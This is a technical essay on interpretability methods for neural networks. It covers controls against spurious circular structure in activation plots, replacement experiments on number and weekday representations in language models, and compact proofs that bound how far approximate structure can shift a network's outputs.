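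Other fields have run into this problem. The waves in maps of human genetic variation that geneticists interpreted as traces of particular migrations resemble the sinusoidal artefacts produced by data that vary smoothly across space. *Systematic analysis on the horse-shoe-like effect in PCA plots of scRNA-seq data* found wave-shaped components, which form a horseshoe when plotted together, both in simulated data and in measurements of gene activity in human embryo cells. The forum post *The purposeful drunkard* warns about plots of a neural network's activations from layer to layer. These plots will look structured even if each layer adds an unrelated random change and the processing has no pattern.

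More specialised methods can also mislead. Dyer and Kording note that jPCA, which was designed to find rotations in neural activity, can find them where none exist. The same caution applies to fitting rotation matrices to activations, because there is always a best-fitting rotation, even if it fits badly.

### A control on twelve points

Suppose a researcher has activations for the twelve hours on a clock and suspects that they form a circle. A random walk is a good control because it is smooth but has no cycle. Comparing the activations with a random walk takes five steps.

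1. Choose a score. Take the first two principal components, rescale them to equal variance, and fit each with a cosine and a sine that go once around the twelve hours. The score is the share of the variance that these fits explain. A perfect clock scores 1.
2. Shuffle the labels. If the hours are assigned to the points at random, the average score is 2/11, or 0.18, because the fit uses two of the eleven directions in which twelve centred numbers can vary.
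3. Generate the walk. Start at any point in a space with thousands of dimensions and take eleven random steps of similar size, each independent of the others. Label the twelve points 0 to 11.
4. Find its components. In so many dimensions, chance hardly affects the result. At point i, the first component is proportional to cos(15° × (i + ½)) and the second to cos(30° × (i + ½)). Together they hold 77 percent of the variance.
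5. Score it. The second component already is a wave that goes once around the clock, so the fit explains all of it. The first is only half a wave, but the fit still explains 73 percent. The walk's score is the average, 0.87.

A network that scored 0.87 would easily beat the shuffled labels but do no better than a random walk. The plot could also mislead, because the walk's twelve points go around the centre in the right order through about 270 degrees, and a hopeful observer might mistake them for a distorted clock.

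The step from the last point back to the first distinguishes the walk from a clock. On a clock this step is as long as any other, but in the walk it is 4.8 times the average. The researcher can also hold out this step, fit one 2×2 matrix to the other eleven, and use the matrix to predict it. The prediction is exact for a perfect clock, but for the walk it misses by 92 percent of the distance between the last point and the first.

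### What each control can rule out

Shuffling the labels tests whether points match hours better than they would by chance. A related test shuffles the values within each coordinate separately to check whether the components are stronger than unrelated coordinates would produce. The software package *PCAtest* uses shuffling because the common alternative, resampling whole observations, preserves the correlations and so can't provide a baseline without them. *Sleep reveals dynamics integrating and segregating movement and stimulus representations in V1* used a stricter version on recordings of neurons. It found the components in one part of the data, shuffled the neurons' identities in another part, and repeated this 10,000 times to measure how much variance the components would capture by chance. Smooth data pass all these tests because shuffling also destroys the smoothness.

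An untrained network with the same architecture shows what the inputs contribute. Images of an object at successive angles already form a smooth loop, and random weights may largely preserve it. If a network instead starts with a random vector for each hour, there should be no loop before training, so a circle that appears later comes from training. This control can't show whether the network needs the circle for its task or picked it up from the statistics of its data. For language models, word embeddings trained on the same text are a better baseline. If their circle is as good as the language model's, the language model's circle isn't evidence of anything beyond co-occurrence.

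Held-out group elements are the most demanding control here because they test the law of composition directly. The researcher fits matrices for some shifts and multiplies them to predict others, including cases that wrap around at twelve. Smoothness alone makes neighbouring points predictable, but it does not make a shift of eleven followed by a shift of one return to the start.

Even this control has a limit, as a small change to the random walk shows. Subtracting the average of twelve random steps from each step makes the walk end where it started. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the first two components of this closed walk form an almost exact circle with 63 percent of the variance. The circle passes both the held-out test and the label shuffle. Similarity between neighbours all the way around is enough to produce such a circle, and the months have that similarity in ordinary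 text.

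## Replacing the learned structure with the exact one

A circle of activations can pass every control for artefacts and still have no effect on a network's answers. To measure its effect, a researcher can replace the learned activations with an exact circle, run the rest of the network, and compare the new answers with the original answers. The reverse experiment removes the exact circle and keeps only the residual, which is the difference between the learned activations and the exact circle. Both experiments cover only the inputs the researcher tries, so a guarantee for all inputs requires other methods.

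### Two experiments and four outcomes

Let h(x) be the activations at some layer for input x, and let m be their average over all inputs. Let s(x) be the part that the exact structure accounts for, such as a point on a perfect circle, measured from m. The residual is then r(x) = h(x) − m − s(x). If F stands for the rest of the network, the original output is F(h(x)), and the two experiments compute

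- replacement: F(m + s(x))
- residual only: F(m + r(x))

Both keep the average m because later layers have only received activations near it. Without m, the output could collapse for reasons unrelated to the structure.

| Replacement | Residual only | What it means for the inputs tested |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Fails | The answers depend on the structure, and the misfit hardly matters |
| Works | Works | Each part carries enough information, so the network may not normally use the structure |
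| Fails | Fails | The network needs both parts, or the altered activations disrupt it |
| Fails | Works | The structure plays little or no part in the answers |

Chughtai and colleagues got the first result from their deletions in the permutation network. A lookup-table network that contains an exact circle but never uses it would produce the last result.

If both parts work, the researcher can test which has more influence on the answer by keeping the residual for x and inserting the structure for a different input y, which gives F(m + s(y) + r(x)). If the network gives the answer for y, the structure outweighs the residual.

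### Why variance explained does not predict the result

Later layers may amplify a low-variance direction and discard a high-variance one. Suppose a layer has two coordinates with standard deviations of 10 and 1, and the next layer discards the first and multiplies the second by 5. A structure that fits only the first coordinate explains 99 percent of the variance, but replacing the activations with it removes everything the network uses.

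Something similar happens in trained networks. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a small network that had learned one easy feature and one hard one. With only the top two principal components of its activations, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four to identify the hard one better than chance.

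Even a small error in a fitted direction can be too large for the task. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, fitted a straight line to the activations of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, for the numbers 0 to 99, with an R² of 0.997. When they added numbers by adding positions on this line, they got fewer than 20 percent of the sums right, whereas GPT-J got more than 80 percent. The numbers 0 to 99 have a standard deviation of about 29, so the unexplained 0.3 percent of the variance corresponds to a typical error of 1.6, and an error of more than 0.5 is enough to give the wrong whole number.

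A strong periodic pattern can be equally misleading. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained several language models on the same 10 billion tokens of text and examined their embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999. The embeddings from an LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger pattern with period 10 than those from a transformer. But a linear classifier predicting a number's last digit did no better than chance on the LSTM's embeddings, while it scored 85 on the transformer's, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

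Other variation can hide the pattern. Suppose a network stored each number below 100 as the sum of its digits. Numbers ending in 7 would have a higher average value than numbers ending in 6, which produces a clear pattern with period 10. But 7, 16 and 25 would all have the value 7, so later layers could not recover their last digits from it.

Fit can still be informative once researchers know which structure a network uses. *Close enough?* (2026), which investigates multiplication errors in language models, cites earlier work in which researchers could predict a model's arithmetic accuracy from how closely its output representation followed sine waves.

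### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark's main experiment is a replacement test on addition. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two integers from 0 to 99, and the models got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 percent right, respectively. They then fitted the activations for a number a with nine functions: a itself, and a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call the curve these functions trace a generalised helix. Adding one to a moves its point on the helix a fixed step along a line and a fixed angle around each circle, so the helix obeys an exact law of composition.

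To test the fit, they ran GPT-J on a different sum, a′ + b, and replaced the activations for a′ with the helix's prediction for a. They measured how much this raised the logit of the answer to a + b, averaged over 100 pairs of sums. The results at the best layer were as follows.

| Inserted in place of the activations for a′ | Rise in the logit of a + b |
|---|---|
| The real activations for a | 8.34 |
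| Helix | 7.21 |
| The four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial of degree nine | 3.09 |

The helix produced 86 percent of the effect of the real activations. It also did better than the first nine principal components, even though they capture at least as much variance as any other nine-dimensional fit to the same data. The helix therefore captures more of what matters for addition.

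Two controls make overfitting unlikely. The helix still beat the principal components when Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted it to 80 percent of the numbers and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the numbers before fitting, the helix had no useful effect.

They also removed the helix's dimensions from the activations, which damaged GPT-J's addition about as much as removing the activations entirely. This removes slightly more than subtracting the fitted helix does, because it also deletes any misfit in the same directions. Together, the two experiments are still good evidence that GPT-J's addition depends on these dimensions and that most of the misfit is unimportant for it.

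The result does not hold for every numerical task GPT-J performs. For multiplication by 1.5, the helix scored 5.16, the principal components 6.65 and the real activations 7.86. The helix also did worse than the principal components on whole-number division and on solving x − a = 0. The activations therefore contain other structure that these tasks use, so any claim that the misfit is harmless must be limited to specific tasks.

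When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was off by exactly 10 in more than 70 percent of cases. The circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 all return to the same point after ten steps, so only the line and the circle with the longest period distinguish these answers from the right one. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that failures to carry a digit did not explain the errors of −10.

### The heuristics objection

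Kantamneni and Tegmark go further and conclude that the models add by rotating these circles, as in the Clock procedure for modular addition. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues instead that language models solve arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", each carried out by particular neurons. For example, it classifies one neuron in layer 30 as responding to results from 4 to 6. The number tokens this neuron promotes most strongly are "5", "005" and "05".

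The replacement test cannot settle this dispute, because it changes the input to the calculation and leaves the later layers as they were. If those layers contained hundreds of separate rules that all used the helix as input, the helix would still pass the test. The two accounts may also overlap. A neuron that responds to results ending in 5 could follow that simple rule by using the circle with period 10. A neuron that responds only to results from 4 to 6 is harder to describe this way, since it would need a very sharp threshold on the slowest circle or a combination of several circles.

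A better test replaces the neurons' inputs. Kantamneni and Tegmark took the most influential 1 percent of GPT-J's neurons, about 4,600, and fitted each one's input with a sum of straight lines and waves in a, b and a + b. With all other neurons held at their averages, the fitted inputs gave roughly 75 percent of the performance that the real inputs gave. This supports the view that most of these neurons read from the helix, but it leaves roughly a quarter of the performance unexplained.

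How the models get from the helices for a and b to the helix for a + b is also unexplained. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the models use the standard formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum, but they could not isolate that computation. Their fits to the activations just before the answer were weaker for Llama3.1-8B, which they think may use additional procedures. The evidence that GPT-J stores numbers as helices for addition is therefore much stronger than the evidence that language models add by rotation.

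### Days and months on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) inserted exact circles into Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Their prompts asked, for example, which day is two days from Monday. Mistral answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of the 144 month questions correctly, and Llama answered 29 and 143.

The test had three steps.

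1. Reduce the activations for the day's name to five principal components, and fit a linear map from these to seven evenly spaced points on a circle.
2. Replace the activations with the exact point for a different day, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average.
3. Measure how far the logits move from the old answer towards the new one.

In early layers, the exact circle had almost the same effect as inserting all the real activations for the other day. It usually did better than inserting only the five principal components, but that comparison left the rest of the activations unchanged, so they still carried information about the old day.

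The position of the circle matters as well as its shape. When Engels and colleagues inserted a circle fitted at layer 8 of Mistral into that same layer, the new answer came out ahead of the old one by 2.58 on average. When they inserted the same circle at layer 6, the two answers were level. They also found a weekday circle without using the day labels, by grouping directions from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many rarely active parts. With that circle, the new answer was ahead by 2.01 at layer 8 and 2.32 at layer 6.

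GPT-2, an older and smaller model, also has weekday and month circles but, like a word-embedding model, can't do the arithmetic. It answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, and guessing would give 7.

These experiments show that later layers of Mistral and Llama can read the day from its position on the circle, but not that the models calculate by moving around it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B instead works out the month six months after August by computing 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February. The sum appears at layer 18, but the circle for the answer does not reliably appear at the same token position until layers 22 to 25.

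The most direct evidence comes from moving activations between tasks. Feucht and colleagues took the relevant part of the activations for a month question and inserted it into an ordinary addition prompt. The model produced the predicted sum, sometimes with 100 added, in over 60 percent of cases. It never produced a month. Sums of 9 and 21 gave different numbers, although both lead to September. A representation of the twelve-hour clock assigns 9 and 21 the same matrix, so the intermediate result does not belong to such a representation.

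This calculation contains exact waves, but their periods are 2, 5 and 10 instead of 12. Feucht and colleagues trained linear maps to find these waves on addition prompts, then used the maps to change the sum in questions about months, weekdays and hours. The answers changed as predicted, which supports Kantamneni and Tegmark's account of how models represent numbers. But Feucht and colleagues had to make the waves ten times their normal size, which suggests that the waves alone do not fully control the result.

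### Seven points or a whole circle

A weekday circle might represent only the seven shifts of the week, or it might represent time continuously, with Monday evening partway to Tuesday. Engels and colleagues found some support for the continuous version, because phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's activations towards Sunday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this on three models in *Spokes, not a Ring* and concluded that the days behave more like seven separate states.

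In Llama-3.1-8B, neighbouring days were between 44 and 60 degrees apart, compared with 51.4 degrees in a regular heptagon. Adding a clock time moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it by similar amounts. Gupta and colleagues then moved the activations for a day halfway to the next day along the circle and asked the model when a train would leave. The predicted time changed by less than 0.02 hours. It changed by one to two hours when they moved the activations the same distance in the direction that separates late from early times, which lies outside the circle's plane.

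The network's sensitivity also varies around the circle. When Gupta and colleagues moved steadily around it at layer 2, the output changed slowly near each day and quickly in between. At layer 28, close to the output, the change was smoother, which may explain why earlier researchers who intervened there thought the representation was continuous. Gupta and colleagues caution that low sensitivity may not reliably identify the activations a model normally uses.

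These results are compatible with a claim about the seven shifts of the week, but they are evidence against a claim about rotations through every angle, even though a smooth curve fits the seven points perfectly.

### Structures made of symbols

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) carried out the most extensive replacement test, on structures that are not groups. They approximated activations with tensor product representations, which assign one vector to each symbol and one to each position, multiply every entry of a symbol's vector by every entry of its position's vector, and add up the resulting tables. A linear map and an added constant then turn the sum into activations.

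This structure obeys an exact law, as a group representation does. If positions are numbered from the left, the vector for the list QMZ, minus the vector for QS, plus the vector for VS, must equal the vector for VMZ. A researcher could measure a network's defect from this equation in the same way as its defect from f(xy) = f(x)f(y).

McCoy and colleagues trained 120 small networks to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. They fitted the structure to each network's activations, then gave the fitted version, in place of the activations, to the part of the network that writes the answer. With positions counted from both ends of the list, average accuracy was above 99 percent in eleven of the twelve combinations of architecture and task, and 97.3 percent in the other. Defining a letter's position by its two neighbours worked less well, even though that scheme has 729 positions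 to fit instead of 21, so the good results do not come simply from having many adjustable numbers.

They then tested GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, on arithmetic, logic, code and three kinds of grammatical rewriting. They replaced the activations for the whole input, apart from fixed wording, at all 25 layers. With the best choice of positions for each task, average accuracy fell at most 2.36 percentage points below the model's own.

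This comparison measures accuracy, which can stay the same even if the altered model gives different answers from the original. GPT-OSS got 76 percent of the logic problems right. Two versions with that accuracy could disagree on as many as 48 percent of the problems if they never failed on the same one. Comparing their answers one by one, including the wrong ones, would be a stricter test.

The exact structure can also work better than the activations it replaces. McCoy and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from GPT-OSS's activations for its final full stop. The network perfectly reconstructed 71 percent of complex sentences from the middle layer's activations, and 96 percent when given the fitted structure instead. They interpret this as evidence that GPT-OSS contains a noisy version of an exact structure, and they favour limitivism, the view that neural networks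 approach symbol systems in some limit but realise them only approximately. They leave open which limit this is, but one candidate is unlimited training, which is also the limit in which He and colleagues' idealised neurons reach exact group representations.

The improvement may also occur because the replacement adds information as well as removing noise. The fitted structure is computed from the words of the sentence, so it always contains the right words, even where GPT-OSS's activations have lost some of them. Engels and colleagues' circle experiments can add information in the same way, because they insert the exact point for a named day. A researcher can rule this out by inserting the exact point nearest to the network's own activations, without looking at the label.

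McCoy and colleagues provide stronger evidence that GPT-OSS uses the structure. They subtracted the vector for one symbol in its position and added the vector for another, leaving the residual unchanged. For example, they could move "polite" from the object of a sentence to its subject. On average across 31 kinds of edit, the model behaved as if it had received the edited input 90.3 percent of the time. If the residual had contained a dominant copy of the original input, most of these edits would have failed.

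In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant (2025) compared networks trained on number tasks with exact symbolic algorithms. Grant used distributed alignment search, which trains a rotation of the activations to find a subspace that behaves like a variable in the algorithm. The researcher swaps the activations in that subspace between two inputs and checks whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. The match was very close, only approximate, or absent, depending on the architecture, the number of dimensions and the task.

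Grant then allowed a broader class of maps than rotations, to account for some of the failures. Like whitening, this can reveal structure that stretched axes had hidden. But a more flexible map also makes a match easier to find, so testing on held-out inputs matters even more.

### Familiar inputs and new ones

An exact structure that reproduces a network's behaviour on familiar inputs may fail to do so on new ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on bracket matching and code completion, then simplified their internal representations by reducing the number of dimensions or grouping similar vectors. The simplified models matched the originals more closely on familiar kinds of input than on systematically new ones. They sometimes failed on new inputs that the originals handled, and sometimes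 did better than the originals.

The helix shows how the first kind of failure could arise. In GPT-J, the leading principal component of the number activations jumps at 100, which suggests that the model represents three-digit numbers differently. A helix fitted to 0–99 would continue smoothly past 100, so it would probably misdescribe those numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not have detected this with their held-out numbers, because those came from the same range as the numbers used for fitting.

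In a harder test, McCoy and colleagues left some combinations of symbol and position, such as the letter C in third place, out of the fitting. If a network stored each combination as an unrelated vector, the fit would have no basis for predicting the missing ones. For nearly all the networks, the fit predicted them much better than it could have if the vectors were unrelated, but this was not true for GPT-OSS's arithmetic. Arithmetic was also the task on which replacement had reduced accuracy the most.

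The missing combinations may have been in the networks' own training data. McCoy and colleagues point out that a network could organise its activations systematically for the combinations it was trained on and still fail on others. An exact structure would then outperform the network because it covers every combination, which is the second kind of divergence Friedman and colleagues describe. The replacement test therefore needs inputs unlike the network's training data, and it should count a case where the exact structure succeeds and the network fails as a mismatch.

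## Bounding the effect of the deviation on the output

Unlike a replacement experiment, a proof can bound the deviation's effect on every input. It compares the margin by which the right answer's logit would exceed the others in an exactly structured network with the maximum difference between that network's logits and the real network's.

### The margin argument

A network's margin on an input is the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit among the wrong ones, so the network answers correctly when its margin is positive. Wu and colleagues use margins to prove a lower bound on the share of products that a permutation network gets right.

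1. Build an idealised network that follows the proposed explanation exactly.
2. For each input, find a number M that the idealised network's margin is sure to reach.
3. For each input, find a number D that is at least as large as the margin the real network could lose through its deviation.
4. Count the inputs for which M is greater than D. The real network must answer all of these correctly.

The loss in step 3 has two parts, because the right answer's logit can be lower in the real network and a wrong answer's can be higher. If f(c) is the real logit for answer c and f̃(c) is the idealised one, D must be at least

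f̃(right) − f(right) + the largest |f(c) − f̃(c)| over wrong answers c.

Suppose M is 3.0 on two inputs, and D is 2.2 on the first and 3.4 on the second. On the first input, the real margin is at least 0.8, so the answer is right. On the second, the real margin could be as low as −0.4, so the proof doesn't establish that the answer is right, although it may well be. If these were the only two inputs, the proof would guarantee only 50 percent accuracy.

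The guarantee holds even if the explanation is false, but the guaranteed accuracy is then usually low, because the idealised network has a poor margin or is far from the real one.

Computing D exactly would mean comparing every logit on every input, which takes as long as running the network on everything. A cheaper way uses the fact that the logit for c is the dot product of a vector of output weights u with the hidden activations h, plus a constant. If ũ and h̃ are the idealised versions, then

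u · h − ũ · h̃ = (u − ũ) · h + ũ · (h − h̃),

and the size of the right-hand side is at most ‖u − ũ‖‖h‖ + ‖ũ‖‖h − h̃‖. The largest values of ‖u − ũ‖ and ‖ũ‖ over all answers need computing only once. After that, each input needs only the two lengths that involve h, instead of a separate calculation for each of the 120 possible answers. The price is that the bound allows for the case where the errors in the weights line up perfectly with the activations, which they seldom do.

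### Proofs shorter than a full check

Proving a bound on the accuracy of one of these networks tests the explanation of how the network works. The proof isn't needed to find the accuracy itself, because running the network on all 14,400 pairs takes about two seconds and gives the exact figure. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging an explanation by whether it leads to a compact proof, meaning a guarantee that takes less computation than trying every input. Writing such proofs for small networks is also practice for larger ones, where trying every input is impossible.

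For the permutations of five objects, symmetry greatly reduces the computation needed for step 2. In the projected-vector explanation that Wu and colleagues favour, the idealised logit for c depends only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹. Changing a and b therefore only rearranges the same 120 scores among the answers, so the margin is the same for all 14,400 pairs and one run of the idealised network is enough to find it. The real network is not exactly symmetric, so D still needs a separate bound for each pair.

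With m hidden neurons and a group of size |G|, a full check takes on the order of m|G|³ operations and the proof takes m|G|². For 128 neurons and 120 permutations, these are about 221 million and 1.8 million operations. The measured saving was much smaller. The full check took 2.20 seconds on average and the proof took 0.75 seconds, excluding the time spent working out which vectors each neuron uses.

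Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and computed guarantees from two explanations.

| Basis of the guarantee | Mean guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% |
| Coset explanation | 0% |
| Projected vectors, all 100 networks | 50.4% |
| Projected vectors, the 55 networks that fit the explanation | 91.7% |

The average guarantee of 50.4 percent is misleading because hardly any network had a guarantee near it. Roughly half had guarantees close to 100 percent, and the rest had guarantees of zero. The whole average comes from the 55 networks that fit the explanation, since 55 percent of 91.7 is 50.4.

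The other 45 networks deviated because the direction v varied between neurons, pairs of vectors were missing, or both. When v varies, changing a and b does more than rearrange the scores, so a single run no longer gives the margin for every pair (a, b). Networks with varying v tended to have higher loss and larger weights, and Wu and colleagues suggest that training had settled on a poor solution. Where pairs of vectors were missing, they speculate that the network approximates the full sum over pairs with fewer neurons.

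The explanation fits some groups less well. By the same criteria, 48 percent of networks trained on the permutations of four objects deviated from it, as did 78 percent of those trained on the even permutations of five.

Proving that a deviation does not harm accuracy also leaves its effect on the network's confidence almost unknown. Wu and colleagues tried to adapt their proofs to bound the loss but got no meaningful result. If we know only that there are 120 possible answers and the margin is at least 0.8, the loss could be as high as log(1 + 119e^(−0.8)), or about 4.0. That is not far below 4.79, the loss from giving every answer the same probability.

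### Why a failed bound is weak evidence

For one of Wu and colleagues' networks, the guarantee was 100 percent from the proof using projected vectors and 0 percent from the proof using cosets, although the weights were the same in both. The 0 percent does not refute the coset explanation. Nearly all the neurons that Stander and colleagues examined were almost perfectly constant on cosets.

The difference comes from how much each explanation leaves unspecified. The coset explanation requires a neuron's two inputs to cancel when the product lies in a certain coset, but many choices of input weights achieve this, and some make a poor network. It also requires the output weights to be lower for answers in that coset than for the others, but doesn't specify how the weights for the others compare. To build an idealised network, Wu and colleagues gave all the other answers the same average weight.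 This network had a positive margin, but the bound on its distance from the real one was far larger.

If the proof fails, the explanation may be wrong or incomplete, or the proof may waste too much of the margin, in which case a better proof from the same explanation might succeed. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary, and that no formal procedure exists for turning an informal explanation into a proof. A high guarantee is much better evidence than a failure, because it is hard to obtain unless the idealised network is close to the trained one.

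A failed bound is still a good reason to look further, since failed bounds led Wu and colleagues to the 45 networks that deviated from the explanation they had proposed.

### When small errors multiply

Gross and colleagues developed the method on a simpler task, finding the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, which averaged 99.92 percent accuracy over all 16.8 million inputs. The networks attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4.

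This task has no underlying group, but the proofs must likewise account for the part of the network that an exact structure leaves out. Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a "pessimal ablation", which sets every unexplained part of the network to the values that would do the most damage. They compared 102 ways of constructing a proof. The one in the second row of the table below uses a theorem that lets them check only sequences with at most three different numbers.

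| Method | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Treat groups of smaller numbers together, assuming the worst | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Also replace the attention scores and a minor pathway with simple approximations | 28.3% | 2 million |

The method in the second row takes about a four-millionth as much computation as trying every input and loses less than five percentage points. Each further simplification loses much more. The last two methods take similar amounts of computation at this size, but the last would scale better to larger networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the same tradeoff between accurate guarantees and short proofs. Among proofs of the same kind, Gross and colleagues also got better guarantees for networks whose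 attention scores were closer to the simple pattern in the explanation.

The main obstacle for Gross and colleagues was error with no structure they could describe. A network's attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. They removed the largest simple components from each matrix and tried to bound the effect of the leftovers when multiplied together. For the network they studied most closely, the leftovers change the difference between two numbers' scores by at most 1.85. A proof that avoids multiplying the matrices out in full can only establish a larger bound.

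| Way of bounding the change | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiply everything out and measure | 1.85 |
| Bound the differences within rows, multiplying some matrices together first | 5.67 |
| Multiply out, then use the product's largest singular value | 10.7 |
| Multiply the four matrices' largest singular values | 43 |
| Bound the differences within rows, one matrix at a time | 97 |
| Multiply the four matrices' Frobenius norms | 2,732 |

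(The Frobenius norm is the root of the sum of the squared entries, without the division by √n in the normalised Hilbert–Schmidt norm.)

On this scale, the attention score rises by about 7 from one number to the next. A change of 5.67 is usually too small to make the network attend to the wrong number, but a change of 43 could make it confuse numbers six apart. The last bound describes the same harmless deviation as the other figures, but it is useless because it is six times the entire difference between the scores for 0 and 63.

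The bounds grow with each multiplication because they allow for the worst alignment, in which the direction one matrix stretches most is also the direction the next one stretches most. Four unrelated matrices almost never line up like this, but a proof has to rule it out. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors don't build up.

### Bounding the error on a clock

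Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, applied the method to addition on a 59-hour clock. Their networks use the Pizza procedure, which averages two points on a circle and then doubles the angle. Earlier researchers had confirmed the doubling only by running the hidden layer on every input. Yip and colleagues explain it with the identity

∫ max(0, cos(s + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(2s − kc),

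where φ runs once around the circle and s is k(a + b)/2, with k measured as an angle per hour. The right-hand side is the score that the network needs, since it peaks when c = a + b.

The hidden layer approximates this integral with a finite sum, as one estimates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, and its phase determines the rectangle's position along the curve. The approximation works only if each neuron's output phase is twice its input phase and the phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle. In the main network, which had 512 neurons, the phases met the first condition with an R² above 0.99.

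The deviation from the exact cosine is then the error from approximating the area under the curve with rectangles. The curve's slope is never steeper than 2, so at a distance t from the point where a neuron samples it, its height has changed by at most 2t. Adding up these changes across the widths of all the rectangles bounds their total error, and a further term covers output phases that are not exactly double the input phases. Neither term depends on a, b or c, so one calculation covers every input.

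For the four frequencies in this network, the bounds were between 48 and 70 percent of the integral's average size, while the actual errors were between 3 and 5 percent. Yip and colleagues count a bound below 100 percent as evidence that their explanation captures something real, but they do not claim that it guarantees accuracy.

The bounds are more than ten times too large because the proof adds up errors that partly cancel. Where neurons are close together, their rectangles overlap and cover some of the area twice, while in the gaps nearby they cover too little. Yip and colleagues could not find an efficient way to account for this cancellation.

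They trained 150 more networks. In 100 of the 151, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights. These 100 networks used 358 frequencies, counted separately for each network, and the measured errors were below 10 percent for 295 of those frequencies. The median bound for those 295 was 40 percent, compared with 85 percent from a cruder calculation that did not use the integral.

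### Language models

The difficulty gets worse with depth. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out how a compact proof could work for a language model, using a crosscoder, which describes the activations at many layers with a single list of features. If ε is the error bound at one layer and the next layer magnifies differences by at most K, the error bound at the next layer is

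Kε + the new error that this layer's description adds.

Suppose K is 2 and each layer adds a deviation of 0.1. The bound on the output deviation is then 1.5 after four layers and about 102 after ten. If K were 1, the bound would be 1.0 after ten layers.

A crosscoder would remove the need to write a new proof by hand for every network, which the paper identifies as the main bottleneck. But even for a model with 33 million parameters, the bounds were useful only within a single layer. Much of the error came from several features acting on the same neuron. Adding a training penalty for this raised the largest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30 to 60 percent, and the crosscoder still reproduced the activations almost as well.

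Interpretability researchers often replace part of a language model with a simpler network whose features people can label. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) bound the error this introduces, one layer at a time. They take a region of activations that covers many rewordings of a sentence and prove an upper limit on the difference between the original layer and its replacement anywhere in that region. They also search the region for the largest difference they can find, so the true maximum must lie between that difference and the proven limit.

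This second number, the worst difference that the search found, helps to interpret a poor bound. In GPT-2, it grew in later layers along with the upper limit, so the replacements do get worse there, and the limit's growth is not just a weakness of the proof. Someone who bounds the effect of an approximate symmetry could likewise report the largest logit difference found in a search next to the proved bound.

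Ladner and Althoff also retrained one replacement to make its error easier to bound, which cut the proved limit on that error by about 90 percent. But their method does not yet scale to a whole language model. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses similar tools on vision models to find parts of a network that provably agree with the whole network across a continuous range of inputs.

### Estimating instead of bounding

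A 2024 slide deck from the Topos Institute lists fine-tuning, sampling and heuristic arguments as possible ways to deal with noise in compact proofs. A heuristic argument estimates the likely size of an error instead of its largest possible size. If each of 128 neurons adds an error of size 0.01 to a logit, the worst-case total is 1.28, which exceeds a margin of 1. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the typical total is 0.01 × √128, or about 0.11, which is well within that margin.

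The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that supported the work on compact proofs, has tried this on one of Gross and colleagues' networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* reports that an argument like the one in the second row of Gross and colleagues' table, but with estimated errors, came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did.

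Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate a network's average output from its weights alone. They start with Gaussian inputs and approximate how each layer changes the distribution's mean, spread and finer details of its shape. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this was more efficient than running random inputs through the network, sometimes by a factor of over 100. The advantage was greater for rarer outputs, which matters when estimating how often a small deviation causes a wrong answer.

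These networks had random weights, however, and training gives weights structure that can make errors all point the same way. An estimate that treats the errors as independent will then understate their combined effect. On the clock with hours 29 degrees apart, for instance, every step falls short by one degree.

### Repeated steps

Errors in the same direction matter most when a network applies the same transformation repeatedly. Suppose a network represents the time on a twelve-hour clock as an angle and moves it forward one hour at a time. Each step should be 30 degrees but is 30.5, so after n steps the angle is 0.5n degrees too large.

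The twelve positions are 30 degrees apart, so choosing the nearest one gives the right hour as long as the error is below 15 degrees. After 29 steps the error is 14.5 degrees, so the answer is still right. After 30 steps the angle is exactly halfway between two hours, and from the 31st step the answer is wrong.

Testing single steps would give almost no warning. If the logit for each hour is the cosine of its angular distance from the stored angle, the margin is 0.134 with no error and 0.130 after one step, a loss of only 3 percent. Each later step removes nearly the same amount until no margin is left.

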